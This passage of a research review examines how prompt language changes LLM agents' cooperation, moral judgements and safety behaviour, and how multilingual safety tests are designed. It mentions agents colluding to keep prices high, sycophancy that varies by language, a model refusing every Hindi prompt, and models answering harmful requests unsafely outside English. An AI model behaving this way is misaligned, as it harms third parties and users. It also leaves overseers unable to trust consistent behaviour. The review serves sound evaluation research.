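Cooperation persisted in all three languages, but the Hindi populations drifted towards defection and the French ones fluctuated most, while the English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies. Cooperation also depended on the shape of the network. It was highest when a few agents had many neighbours and most had few, and it fluctuated widely when every agent was connected to every other or when all were connected to a single central agent.

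The Hindi drift could have two causes. Defectors may have earned more and so left more copies, or mutations may have turned cooperators into defectors more often than the reverse. Even a slight bias in the mutations adds up. If 2% of cooperative strategies turned into defecting ones in each generation and none turned back, only 13% of the original cooperators would remain after 100 generations, even if defectors never earned more than cooperators.

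*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) separates these causes by adding a condition without selection, in which success does not affect which strategies survive. Running this condition in Hindi would show whether the drift continues. The test would also need several populations per language, because 50 agents whose strategies descend from each other are not 50 independent observations.

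The result may also be specific to GPT-4o. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a game in which giving to another agent reduced the giver's own resources. The game ran for ten generations, and the best-performing half of the agents survived each one. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed inconsistently among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer models and found that whether populations ended up cooperative or aggressive correlated most strongly with which company made the model.

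### Safety instructions in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) covers far more languages but studies what agents say in a group rather than how they play a game. Iatrogenesis is harm that a treatment causes. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations to test whether safety instructions make groups of agents safer.

In each simulation, ten agents live in a residential facility under an authority figure and speak once in each of 15 turns. Scripted events escalate from friction between residents to sexual coercion, punishment of those who resist, and enforced silence. Some agents first receive safety instructions, about 200 tokens long, to refuse to take part in harm and protect vulnerable people. All ten speak the same language.

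Fukui scores each group with a "collective pathology index":

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each term is based on how often the agents' utterances contain that kind of text, which z converts into standard deviations above or below the average. A program finds private thoughts by looking for text in parentheses or between asterisks, and finds the other two kinds by matching lists of keywords. A group scores +1 if it writes either private thoughts or sexual content one standard deviation more often than average and is average otherwise.

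The first study made 15 runs per condition with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Agents with safety instructions | Mean index, English | Mean index, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 2 of 10 | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 5 of 10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 8 of 10 | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| All 10 | −1.22 | +1.00 |

Giving all ten agents safety instructions instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English (Hedges' g, interval 1.06 to 3.24) and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (interval 0.06 to 1.92). Scores average close to zero within each language, so the table doesn't show which language was safer overall. Fukui did not predict the reversal or preregister this study.

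Fukui attributes this to agents protecting others differently in the two languages. In Japanese, about 89% of protective utterances appealed to group harmony, such as "let's all support each other", whether or not the agents had safety instructions. In English, 41% did, and agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change of procedure. Fukui argues that vague appeals to harmony let the coercion continue.

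But this cannot explain why the index rose. The formula subtracts all protective speech, including appeals to harmony. Safety instructions increased protective speech in Japanese by a factor of 1.63, so the rise must come from private thoughts or sexual keywords. Neither is clearly harmful here. For example, an agent may use a sexual word to object to what is happening.

The refusal rates also suggest a less alarming picture. When the script called for forced intimacy, agents with safety instructions refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English. When it called for silence, the safety instructions raised the Japanese refusal rate from 52% to 74%. The Japanese responses still count as refusals, even though Fukui considers them too collective to challenge the people responsible.

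The safety instructions were also in English in every simulation. Fukui acknowledges that the Japanese result may come from combining an English instruction with a Japanese conversation. Translating the instructions would test this, but none of the four studies did so.

### From two languages to sixteen

The second study consisted of 1,174 runs with the same model. This table compares groups where all agents had safety instructions with groups where none did.

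| Index rose | Change | Index fell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +1.87 | English | −2.49 |
| Italian | +1.52 | Russian | −1.83 |
| French | +1.23 | Turkish | −1.64 |
| Japanese | +0.77 | Swedish | −0.72 |
| Arabic | +0.69 | German | −0.58 |
| Thai | +0.31 | Polish | −0.47 |
| Chinese | +0.28 | Spanish | −0.39 |
| Korean | +0.15 | Portuguese | −0.32 |

The three largest increases are in Dutch, Italian and French, so the two groups of languages do not correspond to collectivist and individualist cultures. Fukui put the languages where the index rose in the first group and those where it fell in the second, which guarantees a clean split. A better test added intermediate shares of instructed agents. The index clearly fell in the second group, but its overall rise in the first was too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence therefore suggests that the instructions had little effect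 on the index in much of the first group, rather than backfiring.

The two groups of languages differed significantly only in private thoughts, not in the changes in sexual content or protective speech. Part of the split could therefore reflect a stylistic difference in how often the model puts thoughts in parentheses in each language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the materials, and no native speakers checked them.

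Fukui also reports a correlation (r = 0.474, p = .064) between a second index and power distance, a national score for how far people accept an unequal distribution of power. This second index is meant to capture a gap between words and deeds. It adds private thoughts and protective speech and subtracts sexual content. Safety instructions raised it in 15 of the 16 languages, but they call for protective speech, so a group that follows them will tend to score higher.

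The correlation is weak evidence. With 16 languages, its confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.79. Fukui counts the hypothesis as supported because r exceeded 0.3, but he chose that threshold after the first stage of the study had shown a correlation of 0.56. If there were no real correlation, a value above 0.3 would still occur about one time in eight.

In a third study, of 180 runs, Fukui tried to counter the appeals to harmony by telling agents to address people by name. When only two agents in a Japanese group were told to do this, the habit did not spread. The whole group used about 113 collective words for every reference to an individual, compared with 114 without the instruction. So agents that talk to each other do not necessarily pick up each other's style.

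The fourth study repeated the comparison between all and no agents with two other models, in 80 runs.

| Model | Effect in English (g) | Effect in Japanese (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The reversal appeared only in Llama. In Japanese, the other two models' indices fell slightly, but not significantly. The safety instructions also did not reliably increase protective speech in these models, so the instructions may have had little influence on them. The study shows that a result for safety instructions in English may not hold in another language, but its claim that the instructions cause harm in Japanese is based on one model and a questionable index.

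### Groups with more than one language

In all of these experiments, everyone in a group used the same language. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) mixed languages in Welfare Diplomacy, a board game in which seven countries negotiate and move armies. Countries earn points for the supply centres they control beyond their number of military units, so they do better if they can agree to disarm.

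All seven players were Gemma 4 31B agents. Four communicated in English and the other three in German, French or Arabic, and a separate model translated messages between the two groups. Average welfare was about the same as when everyone used one language, but coordination changed more. Failed orders and clashes between armies tended to increase with Arabic and French and to decrease with German.

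The translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite in 46 cases, and games with more of these errors had more clashes (a correlation of 0.34). A standard automatic score of general translation quality was a poor predictor of coordination. These correlations pool 75 games in three languages, so they may partly reflect other differences between the languages. The same countries also always used English, so the results may depend on their positions on the board.

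Each agent read everything in its own language, so this experiment measures what happens when translation distorts messages, not whether agents treat speakers of another language differently. The distortion can be large even in simple tasks. In *Translating the Translator* (Agrawal and Feng, 2026), two agents worked together to answer questions, and routing their messages through English reduced accuracy by 13.0 points in Spanish and 30.6 in Hindi.

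Without a translator, agents would have to read each other's languages, and an agent might get no warning if its partner couldn't. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 203 languages. The models rarely refused a task, but often produced poor translations, code that didn't work or text in the wrong language.

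*Skill Issue* (2026) pairs eight languages in every combination and swaps the players' roles, for a total of 518,400 games. This design could separate the effect of an agent's own language from the effect of its partner's, but one player's win is the other's loss, so the games cannot measure cooperation. The same pairings in a public goods game, with messages left untranslated, would show whether agents contribute less when their partners write in another language, as people in the Basque Country did.

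## Why language could change a model's choices

The experiments so far show that a prompt's language can change how an agent plays, but few test why. Training may be part of the reason. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and give answers that people rate highly. Either stage could affect the model's behavior more in some languages than in others.

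| Explanation | How language would change a choice | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Text in a language reflects its speakers' ideas of proper behaviour, and a prompt in that language brings them out | Different models shift in the same direction, towards how the speakers behave |
| Shared concepts | The model turns every language into the same internal concepts and chooses on that basis | Language makes little difference |
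| Uneven post-training | Developers teach the model how to behave mainly in a few languages, and the lessons carry over only partly | Shifts differ between developers and are absent before post-training |
| Comprehension | The model misreads the task more often in some languages | Shifts grow as comprehension scores fall, and play becomes more erratic |

Norms, post-training and comprehension could all affect the same model at once.

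### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

Much of the support for the norms explanation comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025). The researchers gave psychological tests in Chinese and English to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Some tests measured social orientation, which is how far someone puts the group before the self. Others measured cognitive style, which is whether someone reasons mainly from formal logic and individual traits (analytic) or from context and relationships (holistic).

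*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes tests that researchers ran 100 times in each language. In one test, the models chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues, and they chose circles that overlapped more when tested in Chinese. In Chinese, they also attributed people's behaviour more to the situation, more often rejected conclusions that were logically valid but implausible, and gave higher odds that things would change, for example that two fighting children would become a couple as adults. Psychologists have found similar differences between East Asian and Western people.

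The prompt's language also affected GPT's advice. GPT tended to recommend an insurance slogan about the customer's family when asked in Chinese and one about the customer's own peace of mind when asked in English. When an English prompt described GPT as an average person living in China, its answers moved towards those it gave in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that the original tests had only 4 to 12 items each, covered two models and were not public. Running four questions a hundred times gives a precise measure of how a model answers those four, but little evidence of how it would answer others. They therefore wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE.

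They found almost no overall effect of language. In their first experiment, the models rated how likely a situation was to improve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings in the two languages differed by 0.005, while adding a reminder that people can change raised them by 0.165. In the test of how models explain behaviour, which used a seven-point scale, ratings in Chinese were slightly lower for GPT and ERNIE but 0.57 points higher for Qwen. No model's judgement of logical arguments depended on the language. Only ERNIE reproduced the original result with the circles.

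Sun and Wang's experiments differ considerably from the originals. In their test of how models explain behaviour, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both the English and Chinese prompts. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have removed the difference being tested. Their first experiment was meant to replace three scales of collectivism, but its sample item is about whether two people who have quarrelled will get on better in time. The original results could therefore still be right, although the critique shows that the pattern does not extend easily to other questions and models.

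Sun and Wang report that *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original paper, declined their critique because it did not fundamentally challenge the paper's conclusions. Lu and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the critique directly. In January 2026, Zhang and Lu told Dolan that readers should be cautious about applying the results to other models or versions, and that they do not think AI has a culture in the way people do.

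### Changing the training text

Lu and colleagues attribute their results to the training text, but they did not examine or change it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) both examined and changed training text in their study of Chinese politics, *State media control influences large language models*. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training collection shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or curated.

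They then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general Chinese web text. Every version then received the same post-training in English. All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

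This is strong evidence that text in a language can change a model's answers in that language, and that post-training in English does not necessarily undo the change. Waight and colleagues report on their companion website that the effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

If models absorb views from text, different models should shift in similar ways between languages, since they probably learn from much of the same internet. Chupilkin (2026) reports such a pattern for the war in Ukraine in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20 statements about the war in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (full agreement with the Russian side), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in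 Chinese. When Chupilkin assigned these scores to countries by official language, the country rankings were similar across the three models (correlations of 0.59 to 0.76).

The least pro-Ukrainian score, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Poor comprehension may explain part of that, because it tends to pull a model's ratings towards the middle, which here looks like a shift towards Russia. It is unlikely to explain the gap between Swedish and Chinese.

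People publish a great deal about the war and China's leaders, and they openly take sides. Far less text discusses how much to put into a shared pot with three strangers, so a model may learn a much weaker norm for an economic game.

### Concepts shared across languages

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can record the signals in each layer or alter them to see how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which a model processed multilingual text in three phases. In the middle layers, the model represented meaning in a form that did not depend on the language. *What, Where, and How* (2026) describes related work in which the language-specific parts were mostly in the first and last layers, where the model reads its input and produces its output.

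Researchers disagree about the role of English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes findings that Llama 2, whose training text was 89% English, passes through English when it translates from French to Chinese. It also cites evidence of language-neutral concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers copied internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which ones affect the output. According to *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), they found concepts that are common to all languages but closer to English. In the review's experiment, by contrast, shared concepts formed even when English did not dominate the training text.

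MIT Sloan's article *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, on work by Lu and colleagues, states that GPT and ERNIE process Chinese prompts directly in Chinese, but the models that researchers have examined internally work in a more complicated way.

Even with shared concepts, a model may choose differently in different languages. It can represent "cooperate" identically in French and Vietnamese and still register which language it is reading, which may affect its decision. For example, the Aya-23 paper cites a finding that an opening in Spanish strengthens signals specific to Spanish and weakens others. Shared concepts could also carry a norm from one language into another, as the spread of the effect in Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests.

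### The machine culture study

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested whether a model's answers follow the culture of the prompt's language or that of the developer's country. They gave American and Chinese models eight tasks in English and Chinese, with 100 runs per condition. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 answered the text tasks, and two image generators from the same companies did the drawing tasks.

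East Asian people tend to include more background detail than North Americans, both when they draw a scene and when they describe one. The models did not consistently show this difference, whether compared by prompt language or by country of origin. The image generators drew more objects when prompted in Chinese (10.7 against 8.9), but the language models mentioned fewer in their descriptions (10.1 against 10.9). The American image generator also drew more objects than the Chinese one, the reverse of the human difference.

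In another task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull and the sky or a seagull and a dog. A higher score means more choices by relationship (the seagull and the sky), which East Asian people make more often. Hu and colleagues report no overall effect of language on the score, but their published averages imply two large effects that cancel out.

| Preference for pairing by relationship | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
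|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 |
| Average | 7.04 | 7.10 |

GPT-4o shifted as the norms explanation predicts, while ERNIE shifted about as far in the opposite direction. Language affected both models, which counts against the shared-concepts explanation, and ERNIE's opposite shift counts against a simple effect of norms.

Hu and colleagues propose that models have a "machine culture", a set of patterns that comes from their training and matches no human culture. They attribute much of it to post-training. When ERNIE rated in English how often it would ideally feel various calm emotions, it gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs, and they think this is because post-training made it a relentlessly positive assistant. That is plausible, but they did not test a version of ERNIE from before post-training. Because they used only one American and one Chinese model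 per task, they also could not separate the effect of a developer's country from the effects of other differences between the two companies.

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) report instead that models' values followed the developer's country and changed little with the language. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debate site. However, their main comparison between countries used only the statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast. In that comparison, each group also answered in its own country's language, so the effects of origin and language cannot be separated.

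### Signs of uneven post-training

Post-training teaches a model to handle sensitive subjects in a particular way, so its effects should depend on whether the model recognises the subject. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* offers some evidence from six models, which judged stories about topics such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. The first study named the institutional setting openly, and its 48,128 ratings did not support the idea that languages carry their speakers' experience of good or bad institutions.

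The second study added stories that left it unclear whether the institutions worked. The models' ratings varied more between languages for these ambiguous stories than for control stories about private matters, such as lying to a friend. For stories that openly described a failing institution, the variation was not clearly greater than for the control stories. The proposed explanation is that explicit words trigger a trained response that is much the same in every language, while ambiguous stories allow the norms of each language to affect the ratings.

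This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The main planned test, which compared the ambiguous stories with the explicit ones, missed significance (p = 0.086). The differences between languages matched differences in the countries' institutions only when Chinese was left out, an unplanned step that raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.52. An explicit story also leaves less to interpret, so answers might converge even without post-training.

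One result in the same study points more directly to a developer's choices. When the prompt was in Mandarin, DeepSeek judged the institutional stories more strictly than four Western models. It was not stricter on the control stories, and in English the difference was slight. A norm learned from Chinese text should have affected the Western models too, whereas content rules for politically sensitive subjects in Chinese would affect mainly DeepSeek.

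Refusals can also be specific to one model in one language. In *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, four GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 models rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly everything 60 to 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. No other combination of model and language behaved like this, so norms in Hindi text are an unlikely cause.

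The same test also gives some support to the norms explanation. In Arabic, the models generally rated homosexuality, abortion and premarital sex lower and religion higher. Average differences between languages were somewhat larger in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 than in the two smaller models, although this could be chance. The test therefore does not clearly show that the effect shrinks in more capable models.

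Language affects some models much more than others. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), eight models voted on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, and Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the Romansh figure is based on about 28 answers. GPT-5.4 also changed least between Chinese and English in the psychological tests in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026).

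A model's readiness to agree with its user also depends on language. Post-training is a likely cause, because it rewards answers that people like. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude agreed most often in Arabic, while Gemini agreed more in French and Chinese. If this tendency carries over to bargaining, an agent could concede more in one language than in another without applying a different standard of fairness.

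### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

Models make more mistakes in languages other than English, and the Aya-23 paper notes that performance falls the more distant a language is from English. So comprehension must matter in some games, such as the sales games played in Gujarati, where sellers accepted less than their own minimum. But a model that fully understands a text may still reason about it differently in another language.

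In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the language of a story separately from the language the model reasoned in. Nine models judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly in 847 personal conflicts from the online forum Reddit and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas. Each story was in English or Chinese, with instructions to reason in one language or the other. Changing the reasoning language shifted the share of verdicts that the narrator was wrong by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for changing the story's language. If poor comprehension of the story were the main cause, changing the story's language should have had the larger effect.

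Yet for most models, changing the story's language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, or more. Since the overall shift was only half as large, more of these reversals must have cancelled out. This suggests that the reasoning language pushes verdicts in one direction, while the effect of the story's language is closer to noise.

However, the instruction set a persona as well as the reasoning language, because it told the model that it was a native speaker who thinks only in that language. Reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, and some Chinese models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among the models that mostly complied, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the story's language on the Chinese dilemmas.

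The models weighed considerations such as harm and loyalty similarly in every condition (an average rank correlation of 0.88), but how harshly they judged overall changed. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) similarly found that the moral judgements of 13 open models differed between six languages much more than their reasoning did. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), models rated the warmth and competence of people from 34 Chinese regions. Switching from Chinese to English left the ranking of regions largely unchanged and, for GLM-5.2, mainly lowered the scores.

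The same thing could happen in a game. An agent might weigh its own payoff against the group's in the same way in two languages, but need slightly more reason to cooperate in one of them. Its cooperation rates would then differ between the languages even though it hadn't learned a different norm in each.

Differences in wording can produce results that look like any of these effects. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, models rated humans and AI on qualities such as productivity and emotional perceptiveness. On those two qualities, the ratings of humans and AI differed clearly only in English, and those were also the two whose meaning had changed in the Chinese translation. But ratings of intrinsic worth also differed between the languages, even though the researchers had judged that translation equivalent.

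### Why models shift in opposite directions

In the prisoner's dilemmas described earlier, switching from English to Vietnamese made Claude and GPT less cooperative and Grok more cooperative. With the user's country held constant, prompting in the native language moved Claude's advice slightly towards collectivism and Gemini's towards individualism. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Gemini associates native-language prompts with cultures that value autonomy, while Claude treats them as a cue for deference, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

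Norms learned from training text cannot easily explain such reversals on their own. Developers train their models on different text, but their Vietnamese text would have to contain opposite norms of cooperation. Norms explain changes in political opinions much better, because there the models shift in the same direction.

If models use the same concepts across languages, that would be consistent with some models barely responding to language, such as GPT-5.4 on the Swiss ballot questions. It would not explain the large gaps between English and Vietnamese in other models, or why the direction of the effect varies.

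Between English and Vietnamese, the cooperation rates of Claude, Gemini and Grok all moved away from 50%. If poor comprehension had made the models choose more randomly, high rates would have fallen towards 50% and low ones would have risen towards it, so random mistakes are not the main cause of these changes. The models could still have misread the prompt consistently, for example by treating penalties as rewards.

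For now, uneven post-training is the most likely explanation of the reversals, because each developer uses its own examples, raters and rules. But there is little direct evidence for it. It would fit almost any pattern, and none of the game experiments compared a model before and after post-training.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct test would swap the post-training of two open models that shift in opposite directions between English and Vietnamese. Their developers would need to have published both the pretrained models and the post-training data. Researchers would train each pretrained model on the other's post-training data, then run the same games. If the two models exchanged directions, post-training would be the cause. If each kept its original direction, the cause would be the pretraining text or how well the model had learned Vietnamese.

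A second step, modelled on work by Waight and colleagues, would separate the effect of norms from that of shared concepts. Researchers would train one copy of a pretrained model on extra Vietnamese stories in which people cooperate even though it leaves them worse off, and another on neutral Vietnamese text of the same length. They would then give both copies identical post-training.

| Explanation | Expected result |
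|---|---|
| Norms | The stories raise cooperation mainly in Vietnamese |
| Shared concepts | The stories raise cooperation about equally in both languages |
| Uneven post-training | The original gap between languages shrinks when post-training uses the same examples in both |
| Comprehension | The gap shrinks when the model first works out the payoffs correctly |

Each language would need several independently written templates. The researchers should also vary the language the agent reasons in separately from the language of the rules, without telling the agent that it is a native speaker. Testing the pretrained models would be harder, because a model without post-training tends to continue a text instead of following instructions. The prompt would need to include a few completed rounds as examples, with cooperation and defection appearing equally often.

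## Testing multi-agent safety across languages

Suppose a company tests GPT-5.4 Nano agents only in English, then lets them deal with each other on behalf of customers in many countries. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, this model cooperated in 80% of decisions in English and 57% in Vietnamese. If two agents chose independently at these rates, both would cooperate in 64% of rounds in English but only 32% in Vietnamese. One phrase in the Vietnamese template may have caused the difference, but a company that deployed that template would get the same poor result and could not have predicted it from its English tests.

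A fix that works in English can also fail in other languages. The "headstrong" instruction raised Gemini's deal rate in English but lowered it in Korean, and Fukui's safety instructions moved one model's index in opposite directions in English and Japanese.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Language could contribute to all three. Agents that share a goal can miscoordinate if a translator reverses the meaning of "disarmament". Agents with opposed goals may fight harder if the word for a sanction suggests revenge in one language. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as when two sellers' agents keep prices high. A higher cooperation rate is then more dangerous, so testers have to specify who benefits from the cooperation.

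### What safety institutes have tested

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its members have run two joint safety tests that compare languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tests how two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answer harmful requests in ten languages. The test used over 6,000 translated prompts on topics such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Human reviewers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74% of the other's. Scores in every other language were within about 10 to 15% of the English score and usually below it, although English did worse than other languages on privacy. Nearly all the results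 come from a single run.

The other test gave models tools and tasks to carry out. The institutes had published it by July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), so the models it tested are now old. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Only the first model was slightly safer in English overall, and no language was consistently safer across the kinds of task.

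Each language had 156 tasks, each run once. If the tasks were independent, the difference between two languages would have a margin of error of about 11 points for the first model. The pass rate also reflects both safety and ability, because an agent failed some harmless tasks if it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in this kind of failure. A lower score in Telugu could therefore mean that the agent was less careful or less competent.

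Neither test had agents share a resource, bargain or punish each other. The Network's guidance doesn't cover such tests yet. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends repeated trials, margins of error and sample-size calculations, but it leaves out tests of agents and tests of propensity (how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can do), and a cooperation test is both. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the next round of guidance will emphasize what agents can do.

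It also matters who designs the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the ten-language test because Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers but chose neither the models nor the measures, while Singapore's institute built the tools and led the analysis. The later test gave Kenya slightly more say, since it wrote ten of the fraud tasks. A local partner's say over the measure would matter even more in tests of cooperation, because people in different places disagree about when a generous offer is a kindness and when it creates a debt.

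### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of single harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless answer to 94.67% of them. The main table combines the languages, which could hide a weakness in one. For example, if each language had the same number of prompts, six languages at 96% and one at just under 87% would produce the same total. The card's section on multilingual performance covers two tests of knowledge, in which the model answered 94% and 93% of questions correctly. A model's ability to answer exam questions in Hindi is weak evidence of how it will divide a sum of money when acting as an agent in that language.

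Other developers do not necessarily report more. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) notes that non-English evaluations of leading agents mostly consist of single knowledge questions, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports no multilingual performance.

Caciolai and colleagues at Meta translated a test in which agents use a simulated phone's email, calendar and other apps. Seven agents' task completion rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in ten other languages than in English. The researchers attribute 55% of this gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to errors in the automatic grading. In one part of the original test, agents work with other agents, but the researchers left translating that part for later.

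Safety gaps between languages can be small in newer models. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had the maximum average safety score of 1.00, in English alone and across four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages. The second figure includes the English prompts, so its average in the other three languages must be about 0.49. The maximum scores are a good result for refusals, but they also mean that the test can't reveal differences between languages for those two models.

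*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that most multilingual safety tests judge safety only by whether the model refuses. Such tests would pass a negotiating agent that concedes too much in one language, because its failure doesn't involve refusal.

Refusal is not always a sign of safety either. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but 35 out of 375 answers were unsafe when the same requests were made in five other languages. The comparison leaves out requests for song lyrics, because the model could reproduce English lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. Counting that failure as a refusal would have made the model look safer in Yoruba.

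In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) independently varied the language of the user's request, the web page the agent reads and the reply to separate their effects. When harmful requests were not in English, ten models agreed to fetch a page 67% of the time on average, compared with 47% in English. Translating only the page did not consistently make the answers more harmful. Some answers that looked safe were real refusals, but in others the model cited trouble with the language or wrote something unusable.

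### Preparing a cooperation test

Native speakers should write each language version of the prompt, and translators who have not seen the original should translate it back. This check can miss flaws because a translator may fix an awkward or contradictory sentence without saying so. A few native speakers should therefore also play the game from the text and explain what they were trying to achieve.

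Machines are a poor substitute for these reviewers. When Caciolai and colleagues had a second model review their machine translations, it changed fewer than 9% of the passages, nearly always for style, and made no measurable improvement. The ten-language test also had trouble with machine translation, which kept drifting into Mandarin when translating into Cantonese.

A correct translation can still change the task. One Cantonese prompt used T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test respect for copyright, but the Canadian reviewers judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016. Similarly, a sum of money in an economic game might be a day's wage in one country and small change in another. Grammar can also alter an instruction. Caciolai and colleagues found that agents did too much in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian when the translation lost English articles and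 plurals. An agent told to "return the token" might return every token.

Researchers should then test comprehension. They should ask agents to work out the earnings in sample rounds and to say which of two outcomes is better for the player. The second question would expose a template that describes penalties but asks for the highest reward. Separate copies of the agent should answer these questions. If an agent does badly on them in one language, its play in that language is weak evidence about its willingness to cooperate. Researchers should record unreadable replies separately, not as defections.

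The next step is to cross the prompt language with the cultural label. This invented example gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| | "You are a student in Boston" | "You are a student in Athens" |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 14 | 11 |
| Greek prompt | 13 | 7 |

Switching to Greek lowers contributions by 1 token with the Boston label and by 4 with the Athens label, or 2.5 on average. Switching the label to Athens lowers them by 3 tokens in English and 6 in Greek, or 4.5 on average. Comparing only the English prompt labeled Boston with the Greek prompt labeled Athens would show a drop of 7 tokens, but not how much of it came from the language and how much from the label. Testing both languages without a label would show what happens when users don't say where they live.

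To compare agents with people, researchers should have people in each society play from the same texts as the agents, with the same number of rounds and the same information about other players. Existing results, such as those from the 16 cities, are useful for planning, but researchers can't tell from them whether a new Greek wording would also have changed how students in Athens played. If people and agents both contribute less under one wording, the wording is the likely cause.

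### How many games to play

Suppose that agents cooperate at a rate of 60% in one language and 50% in another. In the worst case for the statistics, play is all-or-nothing: both agents in a dyad cooperate in every round or in none, so each dyad supplies only one independent result. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of dyads per language, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

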